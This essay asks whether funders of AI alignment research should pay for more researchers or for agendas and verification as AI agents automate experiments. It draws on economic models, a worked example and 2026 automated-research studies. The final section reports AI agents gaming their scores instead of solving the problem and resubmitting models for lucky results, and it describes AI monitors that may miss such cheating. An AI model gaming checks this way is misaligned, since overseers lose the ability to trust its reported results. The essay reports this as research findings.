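# Research agendas and organisational headcount when AI systems do alignment research

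## What was the dispute about organisations and agendas before AI could do research?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is a branch of AI safety, which also covers security, policy and protection against misuse. Until recently, people did nearly all alignment research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current AI models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description of the experiment and some supervision. This matters to people who fund or run research groups, who must decide whether money does more good when spent on more researchers or on choosing and defining better problems. People in the field were already arguing over a version of that question in 2023, when AI systems could do little of the work.

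A research agenda is a stated set of problems, with reasons why they matter and a view of what would count as progress. A small example is the work on subliminal learning by fellows at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. The problem is that traits can pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. This matters because misalignment passes in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. Progress would mean finding a way to detect or block the transfer, or explaining why it happens only when teacher and student share a base model.

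People who work on an agenda usually do so inside an organisation, which pays them and gives them colleagues, computing power and mentors. Apollo Research, for example, is a London group that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. The headcount of an organisation, or of the whole field, is the number of people employed to do or support research. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by Transformer, describes how safety research has moved out of universities and into AI companies and non-profits that have more money and move faster. The argument about headcount has therefore largely been about whether to found and enlarge organisations like Apollo.

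### The case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's co-founder, made the best-known case for founding new AI safety organisations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He argued that the field was turning away large numbers of capable people and that existing groups grew too slowly to take them in. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He estimated that there were between 2 and 20 times as many talented people as places. The lower figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting work, and the higher one adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn said that he had no solid method for this range, which he based on his impressions of whom the training programmes and large laboratories had rejected, and that he was biased as a new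 founder.

People whom organisations rejected usually fell back on working alone on a grant. Hobbhahn thought this suited very few of them, since almost nobody with a family or an established career will accept the risk, and the grants were hard to get. A commenter who had once preferred that existing groups hire more people asked several of them why they didn't, and concluded that growth is harder than it looks. A large organisation is harder to manage and slower to change direction, and its teams share a reputation, so trouble in one team affects them all.

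His estimate of how many people the field needs is the weakest part of the case. He reasoned that if alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) or the Apollo programme (400,000), a field of 100 to 500 full-time workers has to grow roughly a thousandfold. He expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, which to him implied tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations might manage tenfold growth in four years, but hardly in two. The comparison is loose, because most of the 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project built and ran plants and did no physics. But the claim about speed does not depend on the comparison, because a field that must grow quickly by any large factor will strain its existing groups.

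Hobbhahn also argued that little would be lost if an organisation failed. Many of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some would have joined teams that make models more capable. After the failure, they could take their new skills to a more successful group. He proposed that funders offer a starter package for up to five people, with $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year of research, including salary, computing and office costs.

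Hobbhahn already knew the objection that bears most directly on the later debate about automation, which was that the field lacks great agendas and people able to lead them, so more organisations would have nothing good to work on. He granted that this was "technically true", but replied that people typically learn to write agendas through years of mentorship or academic work and are then hired by the big laboratories, so there would be few groups if only such people could found them. He thought that others could learn research leadership by doing it. A new group could spend its first year replicating published results, extending someone else's agenda or taking on projects that established groups wished to hand over, and develop its own ideas along the way. This is a plausible account of how researchers mature, but it partly concedes the critics' point, since the new organisation would depend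 on other people's agendas for that first year.

Two replies under the post show how hard it was to tell which resource was scarce. Nathan Helm-Burger, a machine-learning engineer who had led a team in industry, had worked on alignment full-time and mostly alone for about a year and a half, and many alignment groups had turned him down. He wrote that he had enough research ideas to keep a handful of employees busy. He had an agenda but no organisation, and the post led him to a good job. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person working primarily on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder. She wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more, but set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying for the same person's training, because seed grants often led to complications, particularly with younger and less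 experienced founders. She had also held off open calls for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. On her account, money and applicants were available, but the people able to tell a good proposal from a poor one had too little time.

### Founders, ideas and judgement

Two years later Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, shifted the argument from organisations to the people who start them. Kidd helps to run MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers for supervised research. He wrote that applications were growing 2.2-fold a year from would-be mentors and 1.8-fold from would-be fellows, while the number of researchers at work grew only 1.25-fold. He wanted the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years. At 1.25-fold a year, it would grow about sixfold in that time. Tenfold growth would require about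 1.33-fold a year, and hundredfold growth about 1.78-fold.

Kidd blamed the shortfall on a lack of founders and "field-builders", the people who create training programmes and other shared infrastructure. He argued that talented people choose research because it brings more status and often better pay. He also suggested that people who worry about catastrophe rarely have the temperament to launch companies. Grantmakers, he added, had sometimes deliberately held young organisations back, partly because a 2022 memo had warned that mass recruitment would dilute the field. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies grew two- or threefold a year. Kidd called these "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked, and acknowledged that as a founder he had an interest in the question.

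He then answered the objection that the field has too few good ideas to employ people at scale. He argued that several agendas could already make good use of many more researchers, including AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its operators), scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily judge) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations happen inside a model). If ideas were the bottleneck, he thought the sensible response would be to place many bets, through prizes for ideas and incubators for new agendas, and to recruit outside the field, where most clever people are.

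A commenter with long experience of judging grant applications called Kidd's arguments "really quite weak", while agreeing that more people should found organisations. The critic argued that growth is easy, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others can take in many people, but that it is hard to make sure a new organisation does something useful. An ordinary start-up learns from its customers whether its product is any good, but a safety group has no such market, so its founders need their own understanding of the problem and their own ways of noticing when they are wrong. In the critic's view, founders develop these by engaging with the field's core questions and writing about them in public. Without that, the critic thought, young people urged to found something would probably start a company that sells vaguely safety-related training environments to the big laboratories. Kidd answered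 that he knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, against about 150 organisations that promote it. The critic expected many more such companies within a year or two.

Kidd and the critic disagreed most sharply about MATS itself. Kidd said that its standard had risen with every round. The critic said that the typical participant had plainly got worse, to the point where half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd thought that claim false and offered numbers. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who finished every stage), and coding scores and mentors' ratings had gone up. The critic was not persuaded, and had good reason to doubt the acceptance rate, which would also fall if more people had learned to chase a prestigious place. The ratings are better evidence, but Kidd agreed that a growing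 share of mentors cared mainly about skill in carrying out research, most of it machine learning. So the two were largely judging different abilities. Kidd's numbers suggest that MATS was finding better experimenters, but don't show whether it was finding people who could choose what to work on.

Later in the same exchange, Kidd said that mentors might come to value strategic knowledge more because AI was increasingly replacing or supplementing "Iterators", MATS's name for researchers whose strength is running one experiment after another within a known direction. By his account, MATS mostly placed Iterators.

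### How many people the argument concerns

Nobody appears to have a reliable headcount for 2026. Weronika Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, collected all the posts and documents on hiring in the field that she could find in late April 2026, and the latest high-quality estimate among them was from 2023. Transformer gives a somewhat newer estimate of about 600 full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI by 2025, up from about 100 when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018. Such estimates tend to count the staff of organisations that call themselves safety groups, so they miss academics who do similar work under another name.

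In her newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate of safety staff at the leading AI developers. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, gives the totals as roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The digest also notes that about 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI and that the tally doesn't define safety work. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people there still worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work), down from about 30. Hiring may explain some of the difference between 16 and 200, but much of it probably comes from what each person counted.

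Training programmes have grown much faster than any of these totals. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, and found that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Both figures appear to come from her own research, then unpublished, and she said she had been around the field for only four months. If the first is right, one year's graduates outnumber Transformer's 600 researchers by more than three to one, although some fellows attend more than one programme and not all stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations, but Zurek suspected that less prestigious programmes do worse.

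These numbers give Hobbhahn some support, since many more people want to do this work than can find a place. They do not confirm his ratio of 2 to 20, because acceptance rates are based on applications, and one person may send several. Zurek also observed that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. That would be odd if many good candidates were being turned away, unless the programmes are poor at recognising them, which she suspected is often true. She described a shortage of senior researchers who can mentor juniors, based partly on interviews that MATS had held with hiring managers.

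She was blunter about Kidd's thesis, saying she had found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. She guessed that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year and that perhaps only a few of these have much effect. The programmes have kept expanding anyway. A third-party listing for *MATS Autumn 2026* shows a new track for founders and field-builders, and OpenAI has begun a pilot fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

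### The plan to automate the researcher

In 2023, the year of Hobbhahn's post, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, proposed a different source of labour. They set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (quoted in Transformer). They reasoned that existing alignment techniques depended on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the techniques would fail when they were most needed. Leike has since explained that nobody is ready to align a system far more capable than any human, but that he considers it "much easier" to build one that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. That system could then work on aligning the more capable ones.

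Leike resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune reported, and the Superalignment effort collapsed. He now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic and still holds to Superalignment's goal, which experiments with AI agents had begun to test by 2026.

Hobbhahn and Kidd's case for growth rested mainly on the premise that the field can add research labour only by finding, training and employing more people. That premise no longer holds if software can do the work of a competent researcher. Their critics thought that ideas and judgement were scarce, but this might also stop being true, because a system as good as human alignment researchers would propose agendas and judge between them, which could make ideas and judgement as plentiful as labour.

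## Why might automation make agendas worth more than extra staff?

AI systems may not learn every part of research at once. If they become good at running experiments well before they become good at choosing them, research labour will be plentiful for a time while well-chosen problems and reliable checks remain scarce. The argument for spending on agendas rather than extra staff is about that period, however long it lasts. It has three premises and a conclusion:

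1. Execution, the work of carrying out a project that somebody has already described, becomes cheap.
2. Specification, evaluation and verification do not become cheap nearly as fast.
3. Specification, evaluation and verification are complements of execution, so they become more valuable when execution becomes cheaper or more plentiful.
4. Funders and research groups should therefore move money from people who implement projects to specification, evaluation and verification.

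A specification states a problem precisely enough that another person or an AI agent can work on it and a third party can judge the result. An evaluation method is a benchmark, audit or test that shows how well a result meets its aim. Verification capacity is the amount of research that people and tools can check to a given standard in a given time. An agenda mostly contributes specifications, along with reasons to care about the problems.

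### Which research tasks AI takes over first

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) applied this argument to alignment research. He is a research scientist at Resolution, according to MATS's *David Demitri Africa*, and his March 2026 note reads as advice to a team that does its own research and makes grants. He thinks five properties of a task determine how quickly AI will take it over: how easily people can check the output, how well the task is specified, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields the worker has to combine. These properties tend to go together, so he sorted research into four categories.

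Specified execution includes implementing a method from a published paper and running a standard set of tests on a new model. Africa expected AI to be doing nearly all of this work in alignment within 6 to 12 months.

In open-ended technical work, people know the field but have to find the method. They might design a new test for sycophancy, or work out what a pattern of activity inside a model represents. This work can be slow. Africa gives the example of Google DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge supervise them. The team was very strong and had access to automation, but it kept running into problems that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose members' judgements were too correlated.

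Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a precise question that somebody can answer. For instance, researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training to protect other aims. Someone has to define this precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it measures the right thing. Africa thought that most of his team's agendas were stuck at this stage, and for three of the five, the team explicitly said that it had not found the right questions. An AI system could propose twenty formalisations, but a person would have to judge which of them captured the concern. Africa guessed that AI might make this work about twice as productive, with no larger change within 18 months.

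Strategic judgement covers deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, what the field should focus on and how far to trust a model when the evidence is mixed. Africa suspected that AI would take this over last.

Africa concluded that his team should stop hiring or funding people mainly to implement things. He thought grants should go to open-ended technical work and formalisation, while the team should focus on formalisation and strategic judgement and build tools to hand already specified work to AI. He also wanted, with low confidence, to hire "tons of high-taste people", meaning people who can judge which research directions are worth pursuing before the results are in. His advice concerns whom to hire, and he does not recommend a smaller payroll.

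He says the advice depends on four claims. The first is that obstacles such as poor verifiability are hard to overcome by scaling alone. The second is that formalisation, rather than execution, is what holds back his team's agendas. The third is that AI will not take over much research taste within 18 months, and the fourth is that good direction-setting becomes more valuable as execution becomes easier.

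Africa's evidence is strongest for execution, where it includes benchmarks and reports from the AI companies. He described the quantitative evidence for formalisation as "Thin!", and for strategic judgement he relied mainly on the fact that nobody had claimed to automate it. The premise that specification and judgement will stay expensive is therefore much less well supported than the premise that execution will become cheap. Africa also reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had told people that capable executors were a key shortage. This fits poorly with Africa's advice, although Greenblatt also named a lack of taste as the main bottleneck.

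By one of the measures that Africa cited, AI was also improving quickly at open-ended technical work. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 37.5% within a few months. A computer can mark the answers to those problems, which is not true of most alignment questions. Even so, the rise makes it risky for a funder to assume that open-ended technical work will continue to be done by humans.

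Africa said that new ways of checking claims about alignment could overturn his forecast. They would speed up formalisation and strategic judgement more than anything else, and would turn much formalisation into ordinary technical work. The forecast could also fail if taste is less special than it seems. He suggested that people experience taste as an intuitive leap when an AI system could reach the same point by searching.

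### Why checking may stay expensive

Experiments support the premise that execution is becoming cheap, at least for some tasks. In one Anthropic study, AI agents did 800 hours of research on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Hobbhahn's starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 a year per researcher works out to $50 to $150 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. This comparison understates the agents' cost, because the $22 covers only running and training models, not the people who set the problem.

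The agents also had a single score to improve, which many research problems lack. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is similarly limited to failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. According to the paper, its results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

Many AI researchers share Africa's view of which tasks will be harder for AI. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics distinguished having research ideas from executing them, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought that AI systems could easily produce many ideas, and that the difficulty would be telling good ones from bad. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few have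 a very large effect. If so, a group that can run a thousand experiments still gains a great deal from picking the right ones. These are opinions about the future, though, and the interviewees may be overrating the skill they value most in themselves.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a more general reason to expect checking to stay expensive. In their model of the whole economy, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying a result is

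cost to verify = w × t / E,

where w is the wage of an expert checker, t is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and E is the checker's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, whereas an investor in a new company may wait years to find out whether the decision was sound. Experienced checkers can often anticipate the outcome without waiting. But they also earn more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive even as it becomes quicker.

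Catalini and his co-authors also distinguish being able to judge a piece of work from having time to judge all of it. A person who can assess one agent's output well may be unable to keep up with a hundred agents. In their model, agents' work adds to useful output only if people can verify it affordably, and the rest uses up resources and creates hidden risks.

This conclusion is partly true by definition in the model. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once it becomes mechanical, as when a program has to pass a fixed test, so verification includes only the checks that nobody has managed to automate. How much of alignment research consists of such checks is an empirical question that can't be settled with their model.

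### Handing over an unfinished agenda

If AI agents will soon do research in large quantities, an agenda may be worth writing even when its authors have no hope of finishing it. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that partial progress on a slow problem still adds to the directions that people understand well enough to hand over to AI researchers. Future AI researchers could take up even a hopelessly incomplete agenda, and people without one would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The post was a response to people who expect powerful AI within a few years and so tend to favour research that will produce results in that time. Its main example was agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, which could take decades of human effort to become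 practical.

In the replies to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody must direct AI agents towards an agenda. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their agents probably won't pursue it. He concluded that researchers should build credibility, try to get into a position to supervise agents, and put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort. Another commenter disagreed that an agenda needs the leaders' support, because anyone can direct a publicly available model at their own agenda. This holds only while companies keep selling access to their best models, and several commenters doubted that they would. Even with access, an outside group might have far less computing power than the companies.

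A more basic objection was that short timelines still reduce the value of slow research, perhaps tenfold. The commenter did not derive this figure, but argued that the loss was large because distant theory takes time away from work on the safety of existing systems, and because a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas in later research. The same commenter suspected that theorists liked the case for slow research because it justified what they were already doing, and suggested giving future AI researchers less guidance but of higher quality, perhaps about method or verification. Someone else thought that if AI assistance is close, the most important thing to have ready is a way to verify an approach, since people cannot safely hand over work they cannot check.

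Vladimir_Nesov's argument shows that an unfinished agenda can have some value, and the objections do not refute this, but the argument does not show that writing one is the best use of a researcher's time. It is stronger for agendas with criteria for recognising progress, because agents can then do more of the work before they need a person's judgement.

### A worked example

A small calculation with hypothetical figures helps separate the value of executors from the value of staff in general.

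Suppose a project takes one person-week to specify, seven to execute and two to check. A group of 20 people then finishes two projects a week, with 2 specifying, 14 executing and 4 checking. Now suppose AI agents cut the human time needed for execution from 7 person-weeks to 0.35.

If everyone keeps the same role, the group still finishes two projects a week. The 14 executors could now handle 40, but the specifiers can describe only two and the checkers can check only two. Executing those two projects takes less than one person's full-time work.

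If people can move freely between roles, each project takes 3.35 person-weeks and the group finishes about six a week. About 12 of the 20 people are then checkers, 6 write specifications and 2 oversee execution. The entire increase from two projects a week to six depends on this reorganisation. Even so, a twentyfold reduction in execution work only triples output, and if execution took no work at all, output would rise to only 6.7 projects a week.

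The next table shows how many projects a week the group finishes after one further change, assuming in every case that people can move between roles.

| Change | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| One specification serves ten projects | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Checking takes half as long | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| The staff doubles to 40 | 4.0 | 11.9 |

Before automation, sharing specifications or checking twice as fast was worth about two extra people to a group. After automation, sharing specifications is worth about seven, and halving the checking time is worth eight or nine. At Hobbhahn's prices, eight or nine people cost between $0.8 million and $2.7 million a year. A group that could build good tests for less than that should build them first.

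But automation need not make extra staff less valuable overall, even though it lowers the value of people who only execute projects. In this example, doubling the staff still doubles output, and each additional person who can specify and check work now adds about 0.3 projects a week, up from 0.1 before.

The group's output depends heavily on whether executors can learn specification and checking. If only 4 of the 14 can, 10 people are available for that work, and the group finishes 3.3 projects a week instead of 6. This may be the more realistic case, because the field's main training programme has mostly placed people skilled at running experiments. Moving people to new work also takes management, and *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that institutional capacity limits automated alignment research more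 than model intelligence does.

Cutting executors' jobs could also leave fewer checkers later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". People gain the experience to judge work by doing a great deal of routine work, so an economy that automates entry-level jobs stops training its future experts. They expect institutions will have to pay for practice whose main purpose is learning, as law schools do with mock trials. A funder who took Africa's advice literally and stopped paying for implementation might have to pay for some of it again as training.

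### Why specifications go further than checks

In the example, sharing each specification among ten projects cuts the time spent on specification from one person-week per project to a tenth of that. Sharing it among a hundred would cut the time to a hundredth. Any number of agents can work from the same document, so specification time per project can approach zero. But every new result needs its own check. Even if the group never had to write another specification, it would finish only about 8.5 projects a week, since each would still take two person-weeks to check. The group would get the same output by halving the checking time and writing a new specification for every project.

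This asymmetry explains why good agendas appeal to funders who expect cheap AI labour. One person who states a problem well can occupy thousands of agents. Each successful agenda therefore also creates more work for checkers, and a funder who pays only for agendas will soon have a backlog of unchecked results.

Reuse also has limits that the example leaves out. Ten projects from one specification may answer much the same question and so be worth less than ten projects with their own specifications. A mistake in the shared specification would also affect all ten.

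Evaluation methods can make checking more like specification, because a group that builds a reliable automated test once can then run it on every later result for little more than the cost of computing. In practice, this is how the checking time would be halved, and it is a good reason to fund evaluation separately from agendas. The saving lasts only while the test remains a good guide to what people care about, which human checkers have to confirm from time to time.

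### How much depends on complementarity

The example assumes that every project needs fixed amounts of specification, execution and checking. Real groups have some choice, since they can run more experiments to make up for a poorly chosen one, or think longer and run fewer. Economists describe such choices with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, a number σ that measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one for the labour and computing power that go into AI research. The same form with equal weights on research labour L, from people or AI agents, and on specification and checking S is

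Y = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½S^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is the amount of verified research. If σ is below 1 the inputs are complements, and if it is above 1 they are substitutes. With σ = ½ the formula simplifies to

Y = 2LS/(L+S).

If L and S are both 10, then Y is 10. Raising L a hundredfold, to 1,000, lifts Y only to 19.8, and no amount of labour can lift it past 20 while S stays at 10. If S then doubles to 20, Y rises to 39.2.

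With σ = 2, the same hundredfold increase in labour raises Y from 10 to about 302. Doubling S from there adds only 8%, while doubling L adds 89%.

A funder also has to consider prices. Suppose that L and S cost the same per unit at first, and that labour then grew a hundredfold because its price fell to a hundredth. With σ = ½, the next dollar buys 100 times as much research if spent on specification and checking as it would if spent on labour. With σ = 2, it buys 10 times as much if spent on labour instead. So when the inputs are good substitutes, the premise that specification, evaluation and verification complement execution fails. The best policy is then to buy more execution, even if the other premises are true and execution is cheap while checking is expensive.

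Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects complementarity to hold for AI in general. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models every task as a "weak link", so total output stays finite even if output on some tasks is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and the studies they cite mostly put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. They note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% despite enormous growth in computing power, as one would expect if the inputs that complement computers had become the scarce ones.

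For AI research itself, the evidence is much less settled. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research computing power and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 when they measured computing power directly, which makes the two strong substitutes, but −0.10 when they counted how many near-frontier experiments that power could support. The theory does not allow a negative value, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra labour almost useless without more experiments. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. Neither figure measures how well extra execution can replace specification or checking, which is the elasticity that matters here.

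Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, leave open the possibility that human labour will limit AI research, for instance if AI agents lack taste and can help with only some parts of the work. Whether it does may well differ between branches of alignment research. Africa reports a claim by someone he names only as Rohin that in machine learning, brute force can partly replace human intuition, because agents can try many things and see what works. This is harder in theoretical computer science, because it is difficult to check whether an abstraction has left out something important. If this is right, the case for moving money from executors to people with taste is stronger for theoretical agendas than for the empirical work that employs most of the field's experimenters.

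## What have AI systems achieved as alignment researchers so far?

Experiments can partly test whether many cheap attempts make up for a lack of judgement. In 2026, several groups gave AI agents a research problem and let them work on it for days with little help. The agents did well on problems that came with a score to improve. On two open questions without such a score, they did all the engineering but wrote papers that experts rejected.

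### Training a strong model with a weak one

The Superalignment team worried that people could not supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Researchers use two AI models to study a small version of this problem, which they call weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels a set of examples, getting many of them wrong, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The researchers look for ways to make the stronger model perform as well as it would with correct labels.

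In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how they had handed this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The main task for the two models was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's test score, S is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, and C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 70%, the method has recovered half of the gap.

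Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours at a cost of $18,000, and recovered 97%.

The two researchers adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. At eight hours a day, the researchers would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test data into data for choosing between methods. A method chosen for its high score on one dataset will usually do somewhat worse on another.

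Results on new data are therefore better evidence than the 97%. Anthropic reports that the agents developed their best method on chatbot replies, and that it recovered 94% of the gap when the researchers applied it to mathematics and 47% on computer code. The second method the researchers tried recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance worse on code. So at least one of the agents' methods works beyond the data they developed it on, though how well it works varies a lot.

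The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The model's score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's public summary describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but in the fuller account by Wen and colleagues it had recovered only 78% of the gap, while another idea had recovered 93%. The researchers also tried only one simple way of reading off the model's preferences. The failure is therefore little evidence about the agents' better ideas, although Wen and colleagues concluded that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

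Each agent in the main experiment began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as to use interpretability tools or to give some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine without these suggestions. Its members soon settled on a few approaches, and the team recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had, well short of the first team's 97%. In less formal trials, agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, and much worse when they worked from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The vague suggestions seem to have helped a lot, but the main comparison involved only one team of each kind.

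Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had not foreseen the tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Only one of the researchers' three sets of problems, the one on chatbot replies, was robust enough for the agents to work on. The researchers kept the other two for testing finished methods.

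### Fixing failures that people already know about

In other experiments, agents tried to remove a known fault from a model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent guesses what prompted the behaviour, writes new questions to test each guess, and adds similar-looking harmless questions so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. It then trains the model on some of these questions, holds out others for testing, and adjusts the mix of training data over about 30 rounds.

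Zhang and colleagues used A3 on three faults in a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), political bias, and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). All three became less frequent. On the hardest sycophancy questions that A3 had written and held out, the repaired model failed about 5% of the time. The repair was less complete on a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, where the model's score fell from 68% to 42% (lower is better). A3 improved a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, much less, because that model lost other abilities so easily that A3 had to devote 85% of the training budget to ordinary data.

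A much larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, made-up facts, privacy violations and power seeking. They worked on small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, one failure at a time:

1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of earlier methods.
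2. Five research agents start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, compares a few candidate methods, and writes up its choice as a short paper before it has any results.
3. An AI monitor reads the code and blocks methods that break the rules, for instance by training on test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The research agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
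5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result to a shared leaderboard, and the agent begins again.

This loop runs for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. Each failure has three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculates the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method has closed, then takes the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another gets 60%, while one that closes 90% on the first and nothing on the second gets zero.

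The best methods closed an average of about 59% of the gap across the ten failures, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which is exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. More than half of the gap remained for sycophancy, power seeking, made-up facts and overconfident answers.

Because the agents were trying to raise those scores, Chen and colleagues also used tests that the agents could not see or optimise against. They held back one benchmark for each failure, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation, talks to the target model and looks for bad behaviour. The repaired models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements carried over when they applied the methods to models between 1.8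 and 4.7 times as large.

The Petri audits provide the cleanest of these results, because Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to select a method. For both the audits and the tests on larger models, they chose, from the leading methods, the one that had done best on the held-out benchmark. They then measured the larger models on that same benchmark, which may slightly inflate those results. However, one Claude model both asked the questions and judged the conversations in the audits, and a person might have judged some of them differently.

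Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to commercial practice. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples. The agent's result was much better than the failed trial on Sonnet 4 in April. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also caution that the result covers ten failures and not alignment as a whole.

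Agents also cheated in this study. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded them all. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning, so the true share may be higher.

### The contest with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person was paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to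 do so.

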